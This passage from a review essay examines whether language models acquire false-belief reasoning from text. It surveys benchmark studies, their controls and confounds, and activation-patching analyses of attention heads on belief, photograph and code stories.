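The bias that the word "thinks" produced in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models, but what the character knew affected people more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues therefore argue that language statistics could in principle explain the average effect of "thinks" on people, but not the effect of the character's knowledge.

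One explanation is that the word "thinks" itself suggests the belief may be false. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compares "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" with "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". A speaker who is sure that Bo went would normally say "knows", so "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or disagrees. If writers use the word this way, a model can learn to associate it with mistaken beliefs.

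No single word shows whether Sean knows where the book is, so a reader has to work out who was in the room when Anna moved it and remember this until Sean comes back. Trott and colleagues suggest that this is harder to learn from language statistics because it requires a representation of the whole situation. The split between the two effects fits that idea, but people and models can show effects of the same size for different reasons. People may consider why the writer chose "thinks", while a model may only have learned which words tend to occur together.

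Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on the same 192 passages and showed how much this one word can distort a score. The table gives the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of their main training on text. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
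|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 73% |

The 13-billion-parameter model has a lower average score here than in the study by Trott and colleagues, probably because the two teams tested different stages of its training and calculated word probabilities differently. In passages with "thinks", it chose the start location 94% of the time when the character's belief was false, which was correct, and 81% of the time when the belief was true, which was wrong. What the character had seen changed its answer by only 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", it chose the start location in 54% of false-belief passages and 10% of true-belief ones, a difference of 44 points. The 54% score is therefore better evidence than the 94% score that the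 model kept track of what the character knew.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that larger size improves performance on false beliefs but harms it on true ones. The larger models do choose the start location more often overall, but their answers also depend more on what the character saw. Averaged over both wordings, this effect grows from 3 points in the smallest model to 15, 28 and then 46 in the largest. It was about 65 points among the people in the original study.

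Rivière and colleagues found a stranger effect of "thinks" when they asked about the character who had moved the object. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows the wine is in the fridge, but when a passage of this kind ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the garage. It favoured the garage more when David was mistaken than when he was not, as though it had mixed up his belief with hers.

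The same model could identify where an object was at the beginning and end of a story, and who had moved it. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, the model tended to name the character who moved it later. Its correct answers about David therefore can't come from a consistent record of who did what. Rivière and colleagues conclude that these models learned some sensitivity to beliefs from text, but not a robust, general ability.

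### How much text the models needed

Rivière and colleagues also compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo models on about 4 to 5 trillion. Every Pythia model stayed at chance throughout training, even the one with 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo model, despite its larger training set. Only the OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training. A model apparently needs both enough parameters and enough text.

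Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that OLMo 2 scored over 80% on a standard grammar test after only 0.05% of its training text (roughly 2 billion tokens), but did no better than chance on false belief until it had processed 12.5% (500 billion tokens or more). For models at least, knowing the grammar of a language is not enough for reasoning about beliefs. This is only indirect evidence about sentential complements, however, because the test involves choosing which of two sentences is well formed, and a model could do that well without learning that the clause after "thinks" can be false.

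Children need far less language than language models do. Trott and colleagues (2022) estimated that a child is exposed to 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 had processed more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times the higher figure. By the same estimate, a five-year-old has heard at most 55 million words, and the Pythia models still performed at chance after processing thousands of times as many.

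A skill that takes a model hundreds of billions of words to learn may be out of reach for a child who has only words to learn from. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use models to show that language is enough for children. Children may also rely on seeing, on dealing with people or on an inherited ability, and they may learn more from each word. Trott and colleagues point out that an adult's cortex has about 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, and that a larger learner might need less text.

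The amount of text is much less of a problem for the claim that a *model* can learn about belief from text. If the model learns a method that works on new stories, it does not matter that learning it took many times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime.

### Why these scores may understate what text can teach

The best score among the 41 models, 74.5%, is only a lower bound on what a model can learn from text. The 41 did not include the closed frontier models, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that large closed models have matched adults on some theory-of-mind tests.

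Sentence completion is also an unusual test because the model has to choose the next word without first working through the story. When Trott and colleagues posed the passages as questions to 21 instruction-trained models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, but the models still had to answer at once. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models with extra training in reasoning did worse than others on false-belief passages with "goes to get", perhaps partly because the test gave them no room to reason.

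The wording "goes to get the book from the" is also a problem, because Sean can only get the book from where it is. A reader who understands his mistake might still expect the sentence to end with "basket", since the story could be skipping ahead to when he finds it. "Looks for the book in the" would be a fairer test. All 12 stories also share one plot and are in English, so the results may not extend to other kinds of false belief or to languages with verbs that mark a belief as false.

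### Models trained on restricted text

Controlling what a model reads tests the language exposure hypothesis more directly. An early example, *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017), trained small networks on simple generated stories. Some stories gave Sally's belief and then the place she searched. Others described events, such as Anne moving the milk, and ended with a question about what Sally believed. The test stories described only the events and ended with a question about where Sally searched, so the network had to infer her belief first.

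Networks trained on both kinds of story had each half of this inference but failed to combine them. Those trained only on stories with stated beliefs passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief one. They had apparently learned to find a sentence containing Sally and a container, which gives the right answer only if Sally has missed the move. Even networks trained on stories just like the test ones had a median accuracy of only about 55%. They did better once the researchers gave them a separate memory for each character. These networks were much simpler than today's language models, so we can infer little from their failures about what models can now learn from text. But the study shows how researchers can vary what a model's training data includes about beliefs and then test what the model has learned.

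*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tested two models from the BabyLM project, which trains models on about as many words as a child might hear. One had learned from 10 million words and the other from 100 million, partly transcripts of adults talking with children. Each model answered 11 multiple-choice questions of each type.

| False-belief questions | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
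| Sally-Anne | 64% | 64% |
| Unexpected transfer | 36% | 64% |
| Mixed short stories | 64% | 82% |
| Whether an action fits a belief | 82% | 91% |

These scores are too unreliable to establish that child-sized text teaches any grasp of belief, though Dhole calls the models' grasp fragile rather than absent. They are higher than those of the Pythia models, which stayed at chance after far more text, but 64% is only seven right answers out of 11. Someone guessing between two options would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. The 11 questions of each type are also variations on a single original, so a model that happens to be biased toward the right wording for one will often get the others right, and the benchmark has no separate set of matched true-belief stories to detect such a bias. Scores on other reasoning tasks were erratic. In a test of working out causes, the 10-million-word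 model scored 82% and the 100-million-word model 18%.

Researchers can also remove one type of content from the training text, train a new model on the rest and see what it fails to learn. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) calls this "controlled rearing" or filtered corpus training. It is the nearest equivalent to language deprivation for a model, and researchers can do it deliberately, which would be unethical with children.

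So far, researchers have filtered sentences out of corpora to study grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used a program that analyses sentence structure to find examples of two constructions in a 100-million-word corpus. Filtering them out removed 0.22% of sentences for one construction and 0.067% for the other. Filtering out more common patterns removes more text. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), one filter, for sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", removed 18.5% of sentences.

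*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that models trained on 83 million words of Wikipedia could still learn grammatical patterns after researchers removed the direct examples, because other sentences provided indirect evidence. In another experiment, with invented words, models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. These mixed results leave open whether a model could learn about belief from indirect evidence. No published experiment seems to have removed mental-state verbs or complements from a model's training text and then tested the model on false belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that training a model on text without the standard false-belief stories also remains to be done.

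### An experiment with late or missing language

Text-only models have no equivalent of a homesigner, because a model that has processed no language has learned nothing. But researchers could remove parts of language from a model's training data, or introduce them later, and compare the model with people who lacked something similar.

| Training text | Closest human comparison | Account that predicts a loss |
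|---|---|---|
| Complete | Native signers | None |
| No mental-state verbs | First-cohort signers in Nicaragua | Words for mental states |
| Mental-state verbs, but no complements | Children who have not yet mastered complements | Complements |
| No dialogue | Deaf children who cannot follow talk at home | Conversation |
| Mental-state sentences only near the end | Late signers | Any account in which early exposure matters |
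| The same number of unrelated sentences removed | None | None |

The last row would show whether a model did worse only because it was trained on less text. The test stories should contain no mental-state verbs or complements, since a model whose training text lacked "thinks" could fail just because the word was new. Experiments that trained children on complements often had the opposite problem, because their tests used the grammar they had taught. Researchers should also include true-belief stories and stories about outdated photographs, to check that any loss is specific to beliefs.

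The late-language condition would be the hardest to interpret. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) delayed models' exposure to a second language and found that the models did not have the trouble that people have with languages they learn late. A model that first read about beliefs near the end of training might therefore catch up easily, but this would not show that a late signer should be able to do the same.

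The scale of training required is a bigger obstacle. Models trained on child-sized text do not reliably pass false-belief tests, so removing some of that text can't lower their scores much. OLMo 2 began to do better than chance only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens. The filtering in *Under the Influence*, which its authors believe to be the largest study of this kind, covered up to 5.6 billion.

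Filtering would also keep many descriptions of mistakes. "He opened the drawer, but his keys were in the car" has no mental-state verb and no complement, yet it describes someone acting on a false belief. If a model were trained only on sentences like this and still passed false-belief tests, that would be strong evidence that text can teach a model to predict such mistakes without the words and grammar people use to report beliefs.

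## False-belief benchmarks and the disputes over them

The best open model in the 41-model study got about three-quarters of the passages right. The public dispute over theory of mind in machines has mostly been about stronger models that companies trained further on human feedback, such as GPT-4. Researchers gave these models written versions of the tests psychologists use with children. GPT-4 passed many of them, and since 2023 researchers have argued about what that proves.

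### Forty new tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. Kosinski reasoned that tracking who believes what helps a program predict text. The paper also cites evidence that people with minimal exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, but that evidence bears on whether language is necessary for theory of mind, not on whether it is sufficient.

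Kosinski needed stories that the models had not read. In August 2021, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 stories about unexpected contents and 20 about unexpected transfer. In one of the unexpected-contents stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model must complete a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what the bag is full of.

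The first version of the paper, from February 2023, used only false-belief stories, so a model could pass by assuming that the character is always wrong. The final version, published in PNAS in 2024, adds three controls in which Sam's belief is true because she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. The false-belief story and its three controls each have a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories comes with one question about the facts and one about Sam's belief, and a model solves the task only if it gets all 16 answers right.

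GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks: 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. GPT-3.5 and davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, each solved 20%. Kosinski compared these figures with a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children and concluded that GPT-4 performed like a six-year-old.

This comparison is rough, because the scoring was stricter than in most studies of children. If a model gets each answer right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, then

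P(task solved) = *p*^16

Suppose a model must answer all 16 questions correctly to solve a task, and has the same independent chance of getting each one right. It solves 72% of the tasks if that chance is 98%, but only 19% if it is 90%. GPT-4 may therefore have answered about 98% of the individual questions correctly, and the two weaker models about 90%. A six-year-old who had to answer all 16 questions correctly might also score far below the usual figure for that age.

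Davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski corrected flaws that reviewers had found, and 20% once it also had to pass the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Much of the older model's success had therefore come from something other than tracking what the character knew.

### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had already tested davinci-003 on altered versions of two of the original stories, including the one about Sam's bag. In the original version of that story, the model gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

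Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic and specified that its contents were visible. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead her. The model assigned a probability of 95% to "chocolate" and 0% to "popcorn".

The result was different when Ullman asked about Sam's belief indirectly. The next sentence said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag, and the model had to complete "She loves eating". It favoured "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure here too, with the model favouring "chocolate", but Ullman traced this to an accidental extra space in the story. A system that kept track of what Sam believes should not change its answer because of a space, but the mistake also shows that a single failure is weak evidence about such a model.

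Ullman made seven other changes, four of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when the model was prompted for what the character believes or thinks.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
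| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average, just as one hard multiplication can show that a program has only memorised answers. He also thinks we should start out sceptical, because people readily see minds where there are none. He argues that we can keep using the tests for children without concluding that a model that passes them has theory of mind, because children learn from far less language and probably work differently.

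Kosinski replied that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few examples of failure don't show how often a model fails. A failure may also have other causes. For example, a model might get the transparent bag wrong because it fails to infer that the bag's contents are visible.

Ullman asked whether the model had a general method, and a few clear failures can be enough to show that it didn't, though Kosinski is right that a few examples can't give a failure rate. Kosinski's own controls support Ullman about davinci-003, whose score fell by two-thirds when Kosinski added them. They support Ullman less about GPT-4. In the control where Sam's cousin tells her about the popcorn, which closely resembles one of Ullman's changes, GPT-4 correctly completed the sentence about Sam with "popcorn" more than 99% of the time.

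### Shortcuts and what writers leave out

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's whole set of stories to find out whether models were using hints. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.

GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the standard unexpected-transfer stories. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. It did better when someone had told the character about the move (83%) and when the question was about the person who had moved the object (69%). An older model, davinci-002, had scored 67% with transparent containers and 71% with objects on them. As models improved on the standard story, they seemed to apply its usual answer more firmly to stories that only looked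 similar. The sample was small, with only 73 transfer stories across all five types.

One explanation Shapira and colleagues offer is reporting bias, the tendency of people not to write down what is obvious. People rarely write about someone who looks at a clear bag of popcorn and knows that it holds popcorn. So when a text mentions a wrong label, somebody usually believes it. A model that has learned this pattern will predict a false belief even when the character can see the truth.

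If this is right, the problem comes specifically from learning from text. A sighted child often sees people look at things and recognise them, and occasionally sees someone make a mistake, but such mistakes are heavily overrepresented in text. However, the models did well on stories in which the label was correct, so they had not learned that characters are always wrong. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the models used a different shortcut for those stories, choosing the last thing mentioned, which was usually the right answer.

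Training models to be helpful may add to the problem. A model that has learned to treat everything in a user's message as relevant may give too much weight to a label that Sam has no reason to believe.

Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models on six sets of questions, and none did well on all six. They conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That standard is hard to defend unless people meet it, and neither Shapira's group nor Ullman had tested people on the altered stories.

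### Comparisons with adults and children

In a control study for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave Ullman's kinds of altered story to 757 people as well as to GPT models. The models did poorly, as before, but people also failed half of the alterations, so the changes are less trivial than Ullman's title implies. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact, such as that glass is transparent.

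This result rules out the strictest standard, but a score of zero is still a failure. Online study participants often read carelessly, as the many failed control questions in the GPT-3 study showed, so they may give the same wrong answer as a model for a different reason.

The main part of the study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on a wider range of tests. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones the researchers had written. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining "strange stories" about things like misdirection.

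GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains and put them up in her new bedroom, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every answer right. It had apparently made the inference but not committed to it when first asked.

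LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the original faux pas test, where the correct answer to the question about knowledge is always no. Further tests suggested that it tended to say characters did not know things, whether or not the story supported this. Only new versions of the question revealed that both models' scores were misleading.

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models with 73 Dutch schoolchildren aged 7 to 10. Four were base models, which makes the study more relevant to learning from text. The researchers used the original Sally-Anne stories, versions with different names and objects, and completely new stories that kept only the kind of false belief the same.

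Most of the base models did better than the seven- and eight-year-olds on simple false belief, but about as well or worse on beliefs about beliefs. Across all the tests, base models mostly failed, while GPT models with instruction training often did better than the children. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction training helps because it rewards cooperative communication, in which a speaker takes account of the listener and the situation. If so, training slightly more like conversation gave the models some of what they lacked after pretraining.

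But base models are also bad at answering questions of any kind, so the researchers had to turn the questions into sentences for them to complete. They also had to tell the base models where Sally would look before asking why, because these models so often went off track. Instruction training may have taught the other models how to take a test, much as Westra thinks conversation teaches children what an experimenter is asking. The 41-model study fits this simpler explanation, since it found no clear benefit from instruction training when models only had to complete a sentence.

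### Seeing and knowing without sight

Kosinski's suggestion that models might not understand transparency can be tested. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) took 14 stories about mislabeled transparent containers and added one piece of information at a time. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version of each story 20 times.

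| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

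Spelling out that anyone could see inside made no difference, so the meaning of "transparent" was probably not the main problem. Saying that Anna looked helped a little, but GPT-4 did well only when the story also said she recognised the contents. The last two rows show that the improvement was not just because the story was longer or mentioned something in Anna's mind.

Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that the errors come mostly from a poor understanding of the physical world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. They argue that models have never seen a transparent bag, so they have more trouble inferring that a person can see what is in one. This is only partly right. GPT-4 could use the fact that Anna recognised the ice cream, so it was not simply matching the label to the answer. But it failed to infer that someone who looks at something knows what it is, and Pi and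 colleagues point out that this inference is arguably part of theory of mind.

People blind from birth have never seen through plastic either, yet they can reason about what others learn by seeing, so a lack of sight alone does not explain the models' errors. Blind people can use their other senses and ask when they are unsure what someone else can see. A model trained on text would have to learn the connection between looking and knowing from writers, who have little reason to mention it.

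GPT-4 predicted false beliefs in the standard stories but often missed what a person would know from looking. The homesigners in Nicaragua had almost the reverse difficulty, since they could tell what another person saw but failed the false-belief tests. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but the contrast suggests that people without language and models without sight each have trouble with what their experience makes hard to learn.

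### Test stories in the training text

A model may also pass because the test was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Psychologists have often published the Sally-Anne and Smarties stories with the correct answers and an explanation.

Shapira and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the oldest sets of questions. This could be because researchers make newer tests harder, or because models have had more chances to train on the older ones. The team could not measure how much of the test material the GPT models had been trained on, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. But OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that contains one of the six sets in the study.

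Writing new stories reduces the risk that a model has already seen them in training. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 published tests along with new items they had written for each one, and it did not do clearly worse on the new items. This weakens a criticism, reported by Keller and Eisenmann, that the tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. On another set of questions that researchers wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points lower than people.

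However, Hu and colleagues warn that new stories may not stay new, because companies may train later versions of closed models on the questions researchers send them. Scores could then rise because the models had memorised the answers, as with the lookup table in their multiplication example. Partly for this reason, Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of altered stories, and he apologised to future researchers for publishing even a few. A current model that answers the transparent-bag story correctly might have learned what people find out by looking, or it might have been trained on Ullman's paper.

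It is not always clear what should count as contamination. Kosinski argues that earlier exposure to similar stories is unavoidable and even central to the claim, since people also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories about characters with different beliefs. This is fair, because the language exposure hypothesis predicts that a learner will benefit from such stories, and excluding them all would remove the exposure being tested. Exposure becomes a problem when a model has learned the answers to one kind of story instead of a way to work out what someone believes. New stories can help distinguish the two only if they change the plot and not just the names.

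### Stories selected to make models fail

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a program called ExploreToM to generate many unfamiliar plots. The program combines simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. Characters can also watch in secret or miss an event because they are looking at a phone. After each action, the program updates a record of where everything is and what each character believes. If Beth salts an apple after Anne has left, the record shows that Anne doesn't know. The program can therefore work out the correct answers without a language model.

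ExploreToM also searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It adds a few actions at a time, asks the model questions about the unfinished story, and gives priority to the stories with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on questions about the unfinished story *s*. The second term, h(s), is lower if the story is likely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as having three characters. The program could test up to 50 unfinished stories for each story it produced.

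GPT-4o's lowest accuracy across the 18 types of story was 9%, on stories in which characters moved objects between containers and between rooms. This became the headline result, but GPT-4o reached 77% on stories with private conversations. It correctly answered 61% of a random sample of 1,000 questions from all the stories chosen to be difficult for it.

Even GPT-4o's 61% is hard to compare with a human score, because Sclar and colleagues did not search for stories that people get wrong. Such a search could produce a low human score by chance. A person who gets 80% of such questions right, and makes mistakes at random, would get two or fewer right on a five-question story about 6% of the time. An examiner who tried 50 stories would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one like that, and could then report a score of 40% or less.

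But selection does not fully explain the low scores, because stories selected against a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, were also hard for GPT-4o, which got 68% of the questions right. To check the program, Sclar and colleagues answered 100 of the questions themselves and agreed with it 99% of the time. They were not typical participants, but their answers suggest that the stories are clear to a careful reader.

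It is less certain that the models failed because they could not track beliefs. About half of the questions would have the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model only has to follow what happened. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers depended on the character. If researchers used the same-answer questions as controls, as in studies of children, many of GPT-4o's errors would not count as failures of theory of mind.

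Sclar and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 80,000 questions and answers from ExploreToM. Its score on ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne stories, rose from 68% to 95%. On Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs, it rose from 30% to 59%. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, the score was 0.3% before training and 0.2% after. The researchers think it didn't improve because the training stories were much shorter than the conversations. The result could also mean that the model learned to handle this kind of story rather than to understand belief more generally.

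Sclar and colleagues also varied how many of the training stories involved characters with differing beliefs. The model did much better on ToMi when most or all of the stories did. In more than three-quarters of the stories that the program assembled at random, all the characters believed the same things. Sclar and colleagues suspect that ordinary text, such as news, also seldom requires a reader to track differing beliefs. This might help explain why base models needed hundreds of billions of tokens before they did better than chance on false-belief passages.

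### Tests in which models have to use beliefs

All these tests require a model to say what someone believes, but Riemer and colleagues found that a model may not act on what it predicts. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and another model could track characters' beliefs but struggled to work out what to do in response.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapted ExploreToM so that the model had to bring about a given belief in a character, rather than say what the character believed. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but could not tell them anything. For example, to make Liam believe wrongly that a folder is in the cupboard, it could let him see the folder there, send him out and then move it. Harder versions involved beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

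Six models attempted 600 of these tasks. Forty people each did 15 of them in a click-and-drag version, after passing two simple false-belief tasks to show that they understood the game. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model that did better than people. On tasks that required a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not reliably different from people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and two older Claude models did worse. People were more consistent than any of the models when the setting changed, for instance from a hospital to a wedding.

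The researchers also turned each task into an ordinary story with questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions as when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, with a success rate of just under 80%. So some models have a gap between answering questions about false beliefs and acting on them, but better models may not. The human participants did not take the question version, so we can't tell how large their gap would be.

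*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two players try to choose the same word from a list without communicating. Such games rely on Schelling points, which are choices each player expects the other to make because they stand out. Each player has a profession. For a chef and a gardener, the list might contain "oven", "spade", "basil" and "time".

The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

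- If both know both professions, they should choose "basil", which suits a chef and a gardener.
- If the chef knows that the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, they should choose "spade". The gardener has no reason to think of cooking, and the chef should allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "time", a common word that has nothing to do with either job.

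In every condition, both players' instructions specify who knows what. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. When one player knew more, most of the other models made the expected choice only 20 to 30% of the time, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless its instructions included a direction to consider what the other player knew.

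The study reports no human baseline, which matters because the expected answers come from the researchers' own reasoning. Two people who know nothing about each other might not settle on "time" either. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the scenarios, including the word lists.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two games against computer opponents. In the first, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer adapts to the player's choices, so the player gains by anticipating how the employer will react. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, though GPT-4.1 caught up when the researchers had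 it predict the employer's choice before each round. The second game was a version of rock, paper, scissors against opponents that reasoned at different depths, and GPT-5 did better than the 184 people who played.

Asking for predictions helped every model that Sohail and colleagues tried it on. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more when it had to make predictions, though its predictions were worse than chance. Players who changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from less repetitive play, which doesn't require any understanding of the opponent.

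The strongest models in these three studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the best models of late 2026, which probably do at least as well. GPT-5 has matched or beaten ordinary participants at getting others to believe something and at outplaying an opponent, so models can now do more than answer questions about what people think. But even GPT-5 failed about a fifth of the false-belief tasks that Slater and colleagues built from a few simple actions, whether it had to act or only answer questions.

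These successes are also weaker evidence about what can be learned from text than the base models' modest scores, because the strongest models learn from much more than text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success therefore can't show that training on text alone was enough.

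## How models compute the answer to a false-belief story

Test scores often can't show whether a model keeps track of what Sally believes or only reproduces the usual ending of such stories. Several teams have therefore examined the computation inside models as they process false-belief stories, and changed parts of it to see whether the answer changes.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared how models answer questions about beliefs, photographs and computer programs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck selling tacos on Elm Avenue and plans to come back for some later. Once she has driven too far to see the truck, its owner, Bob, moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it, and the right answer is Elm Avenue. In another version, Alice sees Bob move the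 truck, so the right answer is Juniper Lane.

### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Without them, the model could not use the story when it reached the question.

At each token, a head computes a set of numbers called a query and compares it with another set, called a key, at each earlier token. When the head processes token *t*, the weight it gives to an earlier token *s* is proportional to

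exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where q_t is the query, k_s is the key and *d* is how many numbers each contains. The better the query matches a key, the more information the head copies from that token. A head whose query at the end of the question matches the key at "Elm Avenue" can bring that street forward and make it the likelier answer.

An attention head may be active during a story without affecting the answer, so researchers use activation patching to test whether it has an effect. They run the model on one story and save the head's output. They then run the model on a second story, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the head carries a particular piece of information, the answer to the second story should change in a predictable way.

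Sahin and colleagues measured the change in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

effect of a head = [logit(predicted answer) − logit(original answer)] with the patch − the same difference without it

They did this for all 1,920 attention heads in the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, always at the last token of the prompt. They used three kinds of story pair, shown here with the food truck example.

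| What differs between the stories | Story the output comes from | Story the output goes into | Predicted change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice's belief is outdated | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees the move | Elm to Juniper |
| The answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses the move | Juniper to Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees the move | Juniper to Elm |

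The pair in the top row is the best designed. The right answer to both stories is Elm Avenue, so a head that carried only the street name would have no effect. A head that carried the information that Alice's belief is outdated would make the model answer the second story as if she had missed the move and choose Juniper Lane, where the truck was at first.

### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and code

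Different heads mattered for the two kinds of information. Sahin and colleagues use the term "divergence heads" for those that signalled an outdated belief, most of which were in layers 29 to 35. The heads that retrieved the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, the sum of the two sets of effects closely predicted the result, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads.

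The researchers then repeated the patching with stories about photographs, where the answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A photographer takes a picture of the food truck either before or after Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck is in the picture.

They also used short Python programs with a list `a` and a second variable `b`. The line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy, which keeps its old contents when the program later changes `a`. The line `b = a` gives the same list another name, so `b` changes too. The copy is like Alice's belief after she has driven away, and the second name is like her belief when she watches the truck move.

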